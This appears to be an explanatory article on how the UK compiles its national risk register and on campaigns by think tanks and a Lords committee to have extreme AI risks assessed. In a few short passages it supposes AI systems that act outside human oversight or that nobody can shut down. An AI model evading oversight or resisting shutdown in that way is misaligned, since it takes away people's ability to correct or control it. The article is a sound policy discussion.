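# Parliamentary scrutiny and campaigns to add AI to national risk assessments

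## What is a national risk assessment, and how can people outside government change it?

A national risk assessment is a government's list of the emergencies it considers serious enough to plan for, with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The United Kingdom has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which officials and local emergency planners work from, and a published version, the National Risk Register (NRR). Since about 2020, parliamentary committees, think tanks and academic researchers have pressed ministers to use these documents to assess extreme risks from artificial intelligence, meaning risks of global catastrophe or human extinction. Comparable efforts exist in Australia, Canada and the United States. Whether the request is sensible depends a good deal on how officials write an entry and what the entry leads to.

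### Who writes the register, and how a risk gets in

The UK government published its first register in 2008, according to its *National Risk Register (NRR) of Civil Emergencies* (2013), the official collection of early editions. The latest, the government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). It omits some highly sensitive material.

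Each risk on the list has an owner, normally the department that handles the subject day to day, and the owner estimates the risk's likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, runs the process. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each under an independent chair, then review the results, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The panels only advise. Under an internal guide from about 2016, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, a department could reject a panel's recommendation if it gave a clear reason.

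Departments and agencies also propose new risks, so an outsider who wants a risk added has to persuade one of them first. According to a later, undated guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also released, the department then wrote a rationale and cited its sources. A cross-government steering group considered whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry covered, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and how adding it would affect emergency planning.

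The proposed risk also had to be a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning, or a serious threat to national security. It had to do enough harm to present a major challenge to those responding, and it had to be a credible possibility within two years. In general, that meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, evidence that somebody had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. The 2016 guide had set the threshold at 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is the same annual rate.

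That threshold is low, so probability alone would not keep many serious risks out. Two other grounds for exclusion look harder to overcome for a risk like an AI catastrophe. Officials could exclude a risk because they had too little evidence to assess it, or because a more likely risk would have much the same impact. They put these excluded risks on a list of risks "under review".

The second ground follows from the NSRA's purpose. Officials choose scenarios that each represent a type of emergency, rather than trying to list every one, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. The 2016 guide therefore favoured a single scenario for an explosive attack on a crowded place over separate entries for a shopping centre and a street. People who propose a new entry can expect officials to reply that an existing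 one already covers it.

New evidence from another country, or even about a different hazard, can change officials' minds. The government added severe space weather, which can disrupt satellites and power grids, to the register in 2012. In Anderson's *Solar Events* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister attributed this to lessons from the 2010 volcanic eruptions in Iceland.

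### Scenario, score and matrix

Every entry is based on a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. For a flood, the 2016 guide gave the example of up to 360,000 properties under water for up to 14 days. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk keeps planners from comparing the worst case of one with the best case of another. It also means that assessors will often discount a version of a risk that could end civilisation.

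The department then scores the scenario, and only that scenario, for likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance of it happening at least once within a time horizon, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. For malicious acts, assessors weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and turn the result into a percentage. Impact covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and the assessors combine these into one figure. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the likelihood bands and some sample bands for impact:

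| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The top band for deaths has no ceiling. An event that kills 1,100 people and one that kills a million get the same 5.

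The two scores place the risk on a matrix with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, and a risk in one likelihood column is roughly five times as likely as one in the column to its left. Lines around each point show how unsure the assessors are. For the most sensitive risks, the published matrix shows only the average position of a group. A risk's position matters because it affects where effort goes. In the undated guide, risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans could cover many of the rest.

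### A national power cut, from scenario to plan

For example, the 2025 register describes a total failure of the National Electricity Transmission System, the high-voltage network that carries power across Great Britain. The failure happens in winter, when demand is high, and everyone without a backup generator loses mains electricity at once and without warning. Phones, internet, water, sewage, fuel and gas supplies begin to fail, and people die. Small pockets of customers get intermittent power back within hours, and a "skeletal" network follows within days. Full restoration could take up to a week, and some critical services could take months to recover.

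Great Britain has never had a nationwide power failure. Assessors could draw on foreign cases, including a 2019 failure that cut off power to millions of people in South America, and the 2026 edition includes lessons from the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that the 2023 register rated the likelihood at 1–5% and the impact as catastrophic. Those ratings correspond to scores of 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The risk is not on the 2025 edition's list of changed scores, and the 2026 guide still rates it as unlikely but catastrophic.

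A good deal of planning accompanies those two numbers. The energy department leads, and in a blackout it would work with the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, to restore power. Other departments would deal with the effects on services such as hospitals and schools. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) said the Cabinet Office had written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds at which it would take over the response.

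From 31 December 2026, NESO must also be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a shutdown, and all demand within five days. It pays for power stations that can start without outside electricity. These would power small, separate sections of the network, which engineers would then join together. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework* (2024) gave a modelled average of 33.7 hours to reach 60%, above the 24-hour target. Of the 443 companies with duties under the grid's connection code, 202 had met the requirement to keep their sites resilient for 72 hours.

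NESO cites the register's classification of the risk when it explains this work, but the legal force comes from a separate standard that the energy department introduced in 2021 and from the grid's own rules. An entry in the register does not by itself oblige a company to buy a generator, but other bodies can use it as a common starting point. NESO planned to use the register as a baseline for its own annual risk assessment, and it approached the Cabinet Office about feeding the results back into the NSRA.

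### Acute risks, chronic risks and AI before 2021

A power cut is an acute risk, meaning a distinct event that needs an emergency response. The government separates acute risks from chronic risks, which are long-running challenges that do harm gradually or make acute risks worse. Climate change is the usual example of a chronic risk, since it erodes livelihoods over decades and brings more floods. Officials give each acute risk a scenario, two scores and a place on the matrix. Chronic risks now go through a separate process, because officials judge that probabilities work less well for them. The 2026 guide gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk, and much of the later argument is about whether some AI risks should be classed as acute.

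Before 2021, AI had no scored entry of its own in the published register. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2020) combined summaries of risks such as flooding and severe space weather with a section on long-term trends. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) listed AI among chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", so the long-term trends section had probably mentioned it. Outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, the classified assessment contained about AI at the time.

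### What outsiders can and cannot compel

Outsiders can oblige ministers to answer, and some routes require a fuller answer than others, but no route can force a department to propose a risk or the Cabinet Office to accept one.

The most formal route is a select committee, a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes a report with recommendations. Anyone may send written evidence, and the committee chooses whom to question in person. Commons committees can formally summon people and demand documents, but they cannot themselves order a minister to appear; ministers usually come because refusing looks bad. In practice, Lords committees rely on inviting witnesses. The government then has to respond to the report's recommendations, by convention within about two months, but it need not accept any of them.

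The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) came out of an inquiry of this kind. The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, with AI among its case studies. It also had access to a restricted version of the NSRA, which few outsiders get. As a condition of this access, the report does not discuss the contents, so readers cannot check the committee's judgement against the document. Members also held private conversations with two successive ministers to suggest amendments.

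In a debate on a committee's report, a minister responds publicly in the chamber, and members can press points that the government avoided in its written reply. Peers normally debate such reports on a motion to "take note", which does not commit the government to any action.

Written questions are quicker. Any MP or peer can table one, and by firm convention ministers answer, though they decide what the answer contains. In Brickell and Oppong-Asare's *National Security* (2024), the Labour MP Phil Brickell asked whether Parliament would be able to contribute to the next register and scrutinise it. The minister, Abena Oppong-Asare, replied that the government was committed to openness, pointed to a committee hearing held nine months earlier, and wrote that risks were "kept under review to ensure that they are the most appropriate scenarios". Anderson used the same words about space weather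 in December 2025. Jarvis's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used them again in answer to a question about listing loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. Written questions can obtain facts or put the government's position on record, but they rarely change that position.

Anyone can respond to a government consultation, but the government chooses the questions. When ministers called for evidence on a national resilience strategy in 2021, respondents included the Energy Networks Association, the trade association for gas and electricity networks (*National Resilience Strategy Response to Consultation*, 2021). In 2026 the government opened a call for views on its review of the Civil Contingencies Act. Officials should read the responses, but they have no duty to follow them.

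Private briefing may be the most direct route because it reaches the people who draft the entries, though it does not oblige them to act. Some of it happens by invitation, through the expert panels or bodies such as the Royal Academy of Engineering, which has been working with the Cabinet Office on an alternative method of assessment. Because private briefings leave little trace, it is hard to prove afterwards whether one changed anything.

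### The research organisations

Much of the pressure over AI came from a small and closely connected set of organisations. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It was founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who supplied seed money. Resilience First (2021), a business network, noted that the centre's researchers had published a report on the government's method ahead of the 2020 edition of the register. Rees, as Lord Rees of Ludlow, also sat on the Lords committee of 2020–21, so there was some overlap between the people pressing for change and those scrutinising the government.

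The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it worked on similar questions until the university closed it in April 2024. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy was among its largest funders.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that turns research of this kind into advice for ministers and officials, and it too depends on philanthropic money. It gives private briefings and comments publicly on new risk documents. In its response to the 2023 register, for instance, CLTR asked the government to include extreme risks in its chronic risk assessment and to look 15 to 25 years ahead. Its 2021 report, *Future Proof*, had already set out the campaign's main demands.

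## What did Future Proof and the researchers behind it ask the government to do?

CLTR published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021, when the government had promised a national resilience strategy but had not yet written one. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) expected public interest in preventing disasters to fade along with Covid-19, so they gave ministers a list of things to do within twelve months. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had recently written *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran CLTR, and Dannreuther had earlier been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office.

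Ord and his ten colleagues all had posts or affiliations at CLTR, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jade Leung, who contributed to the AI chapter, worked for the AI company OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. Lord Rees endorsed the report while serving on the Lords committee. The American news site Axios recommended it to leaders around the world in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021).

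### What counts as extreme

Ord and colleagues define an extreme risk as a high-impact threat with global reach. The term covers global catastrophic risks, which many researchers take to mean disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people), and existential risks, which would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. By comparison, the NSRA's top band for deaths starts just above 1,000.

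People on the same side did not always mean the same thing by the term. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at the Cambridge centre, wrote the report's chapter on risk management. His *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee set a much lower threshold, which covered anything that could kill thousands of people, harm tens of thousands or do significant and lasting damage. The Cambridge centre used the higher threshold in its own submission. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues added in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* that nothing on that scale had happened in living memory.

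Officials could deal with many of Hilton's extreme risks in the register by correcting existing scenarios, such as those for pandemics. But a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would need the kind of scenario that assessors usually discard as too unlikely.

Future Proof examines biological threats and AI in detail, because the authors thought climate change and nuclear weapons already got more attention. They rated the government's focus on each area green for extensive, amber for limited or red for almost none. AI and risk management got amber, biosecurity got amber/red and research funding got green/amber. The authors explain what the colours mean but give no scoring method, so the ratings are their opinion. On AI, they praised the government for setting up bodies such as the Office for Artificial Intelligence, but thought it spent very little on the full range of risks that safety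 researchers worried about.

### What they wanted done about AI

The AI chapter divides the risks into three types:

- **Misuse risks** come from people using AI unethically, for example by faking videos to disrupt politics.
- **Accident risks** come from systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The stakes rise as AI spreads into things like energy systems.
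- **Structural risks** come from the way AI changes society even when nobody abuses it and nothing malfunctions. It could put large numbers of people out of work, for instance, or concentrate power in a few companies and states.

Misuse and accidents can be distinct events, so officials could in principle write scenarios for them. Structural risks look more like the chronic risks that the government handles separately.

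Most of these examples, such as a car crash, would not threaten a tenth of humanity and so fall far short of the report's own definition of extreme. The report claims only that present-day AI could "lead or contribute to" extreme risks. The chapter describes two clearer routes to catastrophe. One is an accidental nuclear launch after a state has put AI into its command systems. The other, covered in one short paragraph, is AI that matches human intelligence but is not aligned with human objectives and values.

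The chapter makes five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Purpose | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | Let the government anticipate new capabilities and their effects | £600,000 |
| Recruit technical experts | Place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | Avoid raising the chance of an accidental launch | None given |
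| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | Find flaws before an attack or accident exposes them | £200,000 |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Make international talks easier | None given |

The last of these mattered in practice. The ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which the authors considered close to human-level intelligence. No weapon in development would have met that test, so the British definition excluded the systems that other countries wanted to discuss.

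The chapter on research funding proposed that the government spend about £35 million a year on free or subsidised computing power for researchers working on AI safety and socially beneficial uses of AI. This accounts for well over half of the yearly spending proposed in the report.

None of the five AI recommendations is to add AI to the NSRA or the NRR. Progress tracking comes closest, since it could have supplied the evidence that assessors need for an entry. The request about the NSRA, in Hilton's chapter, is more general. Ord and colleagues wanted an assessment that could handle extreme risks of any kind, with the choice of which to include decided during the assessment.

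### Why they thought the NSRA missed extreme risks

Hilton's chapter criticises the NSRA because it tends to exclude future and low-probability risks, does not define the reasonable worst-case scenario clearly, and lacks a proper assessment of vulnerability. These criticisms draw on *Risk management in the UK* (2020), a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon. Its evidence included interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly from before the pandemic.

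Hilton told the Lords committee that work on this paper overlapped with a job for Lord Rees that included campaigning for the committee to be set up. Ord also attached extracts from the paper to a January 2021 submission. Peers who came across these criticisms several times were therefore often rereading the same study rather than reading separate studies that agreed.

According to Hilton, the NSRA went from looking five years ahead to looking two in 2019, and lost much of its longer-term thinking. Hilton also objected to excluding risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, because this cut-off assumes that somebody can estimate the likelihood reasonably well. Nobody can do that for a new technology, so assessors may exclude a risk based on a guess.

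Ord's own figures suggest that the short time horizon was a bigger obstacle for AI than the cut-off. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the cut-off. But if human-level AI was still about two decades away, as a survey in *Future Proof* suggested, very little of that risk would fall within the next two years. The difficulty of defending any number at all was also a bigger obstacle than the cut-off.

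Covid-19 was the authors' main evidence that these gaps had consequences. The 2017 register estimated that emerging infectious diseases other than influenza could cause up to 100 deaths. Civil servants told Hilton that this estimate was justifiable on the evidence at the time, but Hilton cites academic papers from before the pandemic which warned that such diseases could kill millions. The case is good evidence that officials can badly underestimate a hazard already on their list, but weaker evidence about hazards like AI, which have no comparable history.

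Hilton could not tell how officials chose the "reasonable worst case" for risks of very different likelihood, and suspected they sometimes picked whatever seemed reasonable to plan for. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had told MPs in 2011 that a bird flu which killed 60% of the people it infected was "almost unpreparable for", so planners had used the 1918 Spanish flu instead.

That is a defensible way to write a plan for the health service, but it misleads readers when officials plot the same scenario on a matrix and its position is taken for the size of the risk. An AI disaster that no department could realistically respond to might be left out of the assessment for the same reason as the deadlier flu.

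The five-point scale made this worse. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 for deaths if the scale had continued in the same pattern. The evidence recommends a private-sector method that compares two worst cases for each risk, one without any precautions and one with existing ones, to show how much danger remains.

Assessors already considered a target's vulnerability to attack, but Hilton wanted a broader judgement of how well existing precautions and crisis plans would work. This would be useful for AI because officials who cannot agree whether the chance of losing control of an AI system is 1% or 0.001% can still find out whether any department has a plan for it.

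The drawback is that a country is vulnerable to many things that will never happen, and ministers need some idea of likelihood to choose between them. Ord and colleagues seem to have accepted this, since they proposed rating vulnerability as well as likelihood.

### The three lines of defence

A better assessment would not help much if nobody acted on it. *Future Proof* therefore proposed that the government copy the "three lines of defence" structure that banks and other companies use. In a company, the people who run each part of the business manage its risks, a chief risk officer checks that they are doing so, and auditors with some independence check the whole system. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021) set out in detail how this would work in government.

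1. **Units in departments.** Eight small teams of two to six civil servants would manage extreme risks from day to day. One would be an AI Risk Unit in the business department, with three staff and a budget of about £260,000 a year. Ministers would still answer for the risks in their departments.
2. **A Chief Risk Officer.** This senior official would run an Office of Risk Management, with a total staff of eleven. The officer could assign a risk to a particular minister, check whether the department's plans were good enough, and arrange regular vulnerability assessments.
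3. **A National Extreme Risks Institute.** A legally independent body with 13 staff would make its own assessments of extreme risks and audit departments' work. *Future Proof* adds that the institute should answer to Parliament, have security-cleared staff and publish a major report alongside each NSRA.

An oversight committee would connect the three, and the Chief Risk Officer would report to both its chair and a senior civil servant.

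The unit in the business department would have studied the risk from AI and worked on precautions. If the department neglected the risk, the Chief Risk Officer could have held the minister to account. If the NSRA had left it out, the institute could have said so publicly. Outsiders had no body with access to classified material and a duty to look for missing risks, and the proposal would have given them one. According to Hilton, Switzerland already did something similar by sending its national risk assessment to a research institute for a second opinion.

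The headline cost was £8.3 million a year. Ord's working paper puts the cost of the three lines at only about half of that, £4.12 million. The other £4.14 million was a fund for the Chief Risk Officer's first projects, including £2.19 million for AI. The AI money would pay for progress tracking and technical experts, which *Future Proof* also budgets for separately in its AI chapter, so adding up the report's figures would probably count some of the money twice. The estimates were also rough. The working paper prices a new safety authority for military software at £538,000 a year, and *Future Proof* prices it at £5 million.

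The authors anticipated the objection that a new office would become isolated from the rest of government. They replied that the problem was less a lack of coordination than a lack of accountability, since nobody had overall responsibility for risk and urgent business always came first. They also suggested a cheaper option, giving the auditing role to the National Audit Office, which already examines public spending but would have lacked expertise in extreme risks. The main argument for the model is that it is standard practice in industry. Neither document cites an evaluation of how well it works in government.

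An earlier version of the plan, Ord's *Three lines of defence*, also raised an awkward question about independence. It went to the Lords committee in January 2021 and proposed a Deputy National Security Adviser instead of a Chief Risk Officer. It offered help from the "extreme risks community", including around £5 million that philanthropists might contribute and about 20 people who had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. This may have been practical, because few others had the relevant expertise. But the people who argued that the government neglected extreme risks would have helped to fund and staff the institute that judged whether it did. The published working paper does not repeat the offer.

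### How far to trust the numbers

*Future Proof* relies on two forecasts to convey how serious the danger is. The first is a survey of "hundreds of scientists", whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040. The report does not name or cite the survey, so readers cannot find out who answered, how the question defined human-level intelligence or how much the answers varied. A median of 2040 could come from broad agreement or from a group split between 2025 and never.

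The forecast could still prove right or wrong, since 2040 is more than 13 years away. The case for a longer time horizon does not depend on that date, because an assessment that looks two years ahead would also miss a danger expected in 2030. But the NSRA's short horizon becomes less of an obstacle to including AI as the expected date gets closer.

The other forecast is Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord's working paper breaks it down by cause:

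| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

AI contributes more than half of the total, so the headline figure depends heavily on one of its least certain parts. In the January submission, Ord called the numbers "rough personal estimates" and added that other experts would differ. The working paper leaves out that warning and changes "I estimate" to "I calculate". *Future Proof* attributes the one in six to Ord but does not give AI's share of it. No observation since 2021 could have confirmed or refuted a probability for a whole century, so the estimate is still one informed person's judgement.

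Some of the criticism came from colleagues. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). In a later version of the paper, they argue that the dominant approach in their field defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value, not just by extinction. That definition depends on ethical assumptions most people do not share, and they consider it undemocratic to speak for humanity on that basis.

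This objection applies directly to Ord's one-in-six estimate, which includes futures where humanity survives but permanently loses its potential. It is a weaker objection to the request to reform the NSRA. Officials count deaths and economic losses, and they could assess a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity without accepting a particular view about the distant future.

The financial argument holds even if Ord's estimate is far too high. The researchers put the cost of Covid-19 to the UK at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. The three lines of defence would cost £8.3 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they cut the annual chance of a loss that size by about 1 in 36,000. That is a very small reduction, but the researchers could not show that new offices and reports would achieve it.

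### How the Cambridge centre's advice differed

Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre made some of the same requests, urging the Lords committee to ensure that any government risk assessment could deal with global catastrophic and existential risks. Neither their submission nor *Future Proof* asked for an AI entry.

Avin and colleagues were more doubtful about treating risks one at a time. They called it "dangerously simplistic" to focus on individual hazards, because the harm a hazard does depends on the society it strikes. Their method breaks a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a way for the damage to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, the disease attacks the human body, transport networks carry it abroad, and governments identify it too late. They therefore recommended strengthening systems that many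 disasters would threaten, such as power, food and the sharing of reliable information.

That advice is sensible, but it somewhat weakens the case for adding AI to the register. If the best preparation for an AI disaster is a more robust power grid, officials could reply that the entry for a national power cut already covers it. But a plan to restore electricity does not include a way to regain control of an AI system.

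The centre repeated much of this when the Cabinet Office consulted on its resilience strategy. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) submitted the centre's response, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, on 27 September 2021. They welcomed the government's promise, made five days earlier in its National AI Strategy, to take the long-term risk of unaligned AI seriously, and asked ministers to make extreme risks an explicit priority in the resilience strategy as well. They also wanted the public to help decide, perhaps through a citizens' assembly, which risks the government should reduce first. Ord's proposal had left such judgements mainly to ministers, officials and experts.

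In February 2022, after the Lords committee had made similar recommendations, the Oxford, Cambridge and CLTR researchers combined their main requests in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also published. They asked the government to extend the NSRA's time horizon "well beyond two years". They kept the three lines of defence but no longer mentioned the eight new units, and said only that some departments would need more support and technical expertise. On AI, they again asked for progress tracking and more experts, but still did not propose an entry for it.

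## What did the Lords inquiry of 2020–21 find wrong with the way risks are assessed?

In October 2020, more than seven months before CLTR published *Future Proof*, the House of Lords set up a committee to examine how the government assesses and plans for disasters. The committee took evidence from insurers, engineers, emergency planners, the officials who ran the system, and researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. It agreed with the researchers about most of the NSRA's faults, but made no recommendation about AI.

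### How the inquiry began

The Lords sometimes appoint a temporary committee to spend about a year on one subject, which their Liaison Committee chooses from members' proposals. Lord Rees proposed the subject of this inquiry. At a hearing in July 2020, he argued that Covid-19 had exposed a wider neglect of rare disasters (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). His examples, which did not include AI, were failures of the electricity grid, cyberattacks on the internet, accidental or deliberate releases of disease, and massive releases of radiation.

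Rees made the financial case as an insurer would, by multiplying the probability of such events by the damage they would do. The result was in the billions or tens of billions, which he argued was roughly what a prudent government would spend on preventing them or coping better. He called actual spending "peanuts" in comparison. Earl Howe, a member of the Liaison Committee, asked that the inquiry avoid the handling of Covid-19, which several other committees were already examining. Rees agreed to concentrate on questions common to all catastrophes.

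The House of Lords asked its new Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to consider risk assessment and planning for "disruptive national hazards". The committee's twelve members, under Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, took this to cover almost anything. They defined an extreme risk as a high-impact event that would damage many parts of society and get in the way of the government's main aims. The event could be regional and did not have to kill a particular number of people, so the definition was much broader than the one in *Future Proof*. One case study was a 2019 emergency at a single reservoir in Derbyshire. The choice of such a broad definition probably affected how much the inquiry would say about AI.

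The 85 witnesses included three current or former Government Chief Scientific Advisers and three novelists. Members questioned most of the witnesses without having read the restricted version of the NSRA, which they did not see until June 2021, the month they finished taking oral evidence. They saw only the version marked Official-Sensitive, so their judgement of the NSRA does not cover risks with the higher classification of Secret.

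### Why two years was too short

The 2019 NSRA contained about 130 risks and looked two years ahead. The committee concluded that this short horizon led the government to underrate unlikely and slow-moving risks, and left it with outdated assessments of fast-changing ones. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told members, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

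Roger Hargreaves defended the short horizon. He ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the NSRA. He argued that assessors can give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period, and that over a longer one they become less certain which way the risk will go.

This defence is reasonable for some purposes. A local emergency planner deciding what to buy this year needs to know about this winter's floods, and gains little from a guess about 2040. But a more confident answer to a narrower question can still mislead a minister deciding what to start working on now, particularly if the work will take ten years.

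The effect on a risk's score can be large. If the danger is the same every year, a hypothetical disaster with a 10% chance of happening within the next 20 years has about a 0.53% chance of happening in any one year. That chance rises to about 1% over two years and 2.6% over five.

The yearly danger from a new technology may well grow. If it starts at zero and rises in a straight line, and the total over the 20 years is still 10%, the danger accumulated since the start grows with the square of the time. The first two years, a tenth of the period, therefore contain only about a hundredth of the total danger.

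The table gives both versions, with the scores they would get under the likelihood bands in the 2025 register:

| Horizon | Chance if the danger is constant | Score | Chance if the danger rises from zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.05% | 3 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 5 years | 2.6% | 3 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 15 years | 7.6% | 4 | 5.8% | 4 |
| 20 years | 10% | 4 | 10% | 4 |

When the horizon shrinks from 20 years to two, the rising risk moves three columns to the left on the matrix but stays at the same height, because its impact score does not change. The 2019 assessment used wider steps, with each point representing ten times the likelihood of the one below, so the same risk would have lost about two points.

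A longer horizon would also raise the scores of steady risks, such as floods, but their order would stay much the same. A short horizon distorts the comparison between a steady risk and a growing one. The two risks in the table are equally likely over 20 years, yet over two years the steady one appears ten times as likely. An official who used the two-year figures to decide which risk deserved a plan would always choose the steady one.

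The example assumes that the danger grows over time. If engineers instead make AI safer as they learn more about it, the danger could fall, and a short horizon would then overstate the long-term danger. The arithmetic does not establish which will happen, but it does show that a two-year assessment has almost no way of capturing a growing danger.

A research programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, suggested that assessors should also record a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. Other witnesses wanted officials to update the NSRA constantly. Gideon Henderson, the chief scientific adviser at the environment department, agreed that officials should monitor risks continuously but wanted to keep a regular deadline, because without one nobody has to reach a decision.

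### What the scores conceal

The committee found that, over any time horizon, the likelihood estimates for many risks were uncertain by at least a factor of ten, especially for malicious attacks, where assessors have no series of past cases to count. Each point on the scale represents a tenfold difference in likelihood, so that uncertainty is enough to put a risk in the wrong column of the matrix. Assessors also used different methods for attacks and accidents, which Vallance warned could skew both planning and funding. He advised decision-makers against judging a risk's priority directly from its position on the matrix.

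Members also concluded that the matrix might give its users false confidence. That criticism seems fair for a risk like an AI catastrophe, where informed people's estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. It is much weaker for river flooding, which has long records.

Impact is easier to estimate, but Sir John Beddington, an earlier chief scientific adviser, considered the overall impact score meaningless because it averaged such different kinds of harm. Suppose one disaster scores 5 for human welfare and 1 for each of the six other kinds of harm, while another scores 2 for all seven. Their plain averages are about 1.6 and 2, so the disaster with the maximum score for harm to people ranks lower. In the 2019 assessment, each extra point also meant ten times as much harm, so a 5 represented a thousand times the harm of a 2, and averaging the points hides most of that difference. Beddington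 wanted officials to publish the separate scores and show how widely each could vary.

Beddington, Vallance and a third chief scientific adviser, Sir Mark Walport, suggested using several scenarios for a risk instead of one reasonable worst case, which the committee called a subjective judgement. Assessors could then keep a moderate scenario for local planners as well as the severe one. An AI entry might need several scenarios more than most entries, since a faulty system that disrupts hospitals for a day requires very different plans from a system that nobody can shut down.

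This part of the report relies on testimony. Many of the witnesses had run or advised the system, so their opinions deserve weight, but the committee cited no study comparing past likelihood scores with what later happened. Its best-known example of a bad estimate was the one for diseases like Covid-19, but a single case cannot show how often the method fails.

### Linked risks and closed doors

Assessors scored each event separately, although one disaster often sets off others. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team simulated on models of British infrastructure also brought down other services that needed power. In a similar study of flooding, 15% of homes were at risk from the water itself, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk, so a score for the flood alone would leave out much of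 the harm.

Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that reviews natural hazards, said that no country had found a neat way to assess linked risks. The committee proposed dealing with this by planning around consequences more than causes.

The committee also complained that the NSRA was too long and grew with every edition. David Blagden, a lecturer in international security at Exeter, thought officials kept adding risks because they did not want to be caught out by one they had not listed. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, doubted that a comprehensive list was worth attempting, because it would still miss many disasters. These arguments were awkward for anyone who wanted to add a risk, since an official could have cited the committee's advice on length as a reason to leave AI out.

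Secrecy made all these faults harder to find. Nine expert groups reviewed parts of the assessment, but details such as their membership were not readily available. Lisk said that some agencies in the partnership lacked the security clearance to review the whole process. Hargreaves accepted the general point and said that getting independent challenge into the next assessment was probably the secretariat's highest priority.

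Blagden distinguished between secrecy about attacks, which can be necessary, and secrecy about accidents and natural hazards, which mostly keeps experts from correcting mistakes. After reading the Official-Sensitive version, the committee decided that much of it did not need to be secret. Officials might reply that even an innocent-looking entry can reveal weak points. Outsiders cannot check whether the committee was right. AI risks include both attacks and accidents. A plan for stopping a terrorist who uses AI may need protection, while an assessment of how a system could fail by accident would probably benefit from outside review.

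### The technology session

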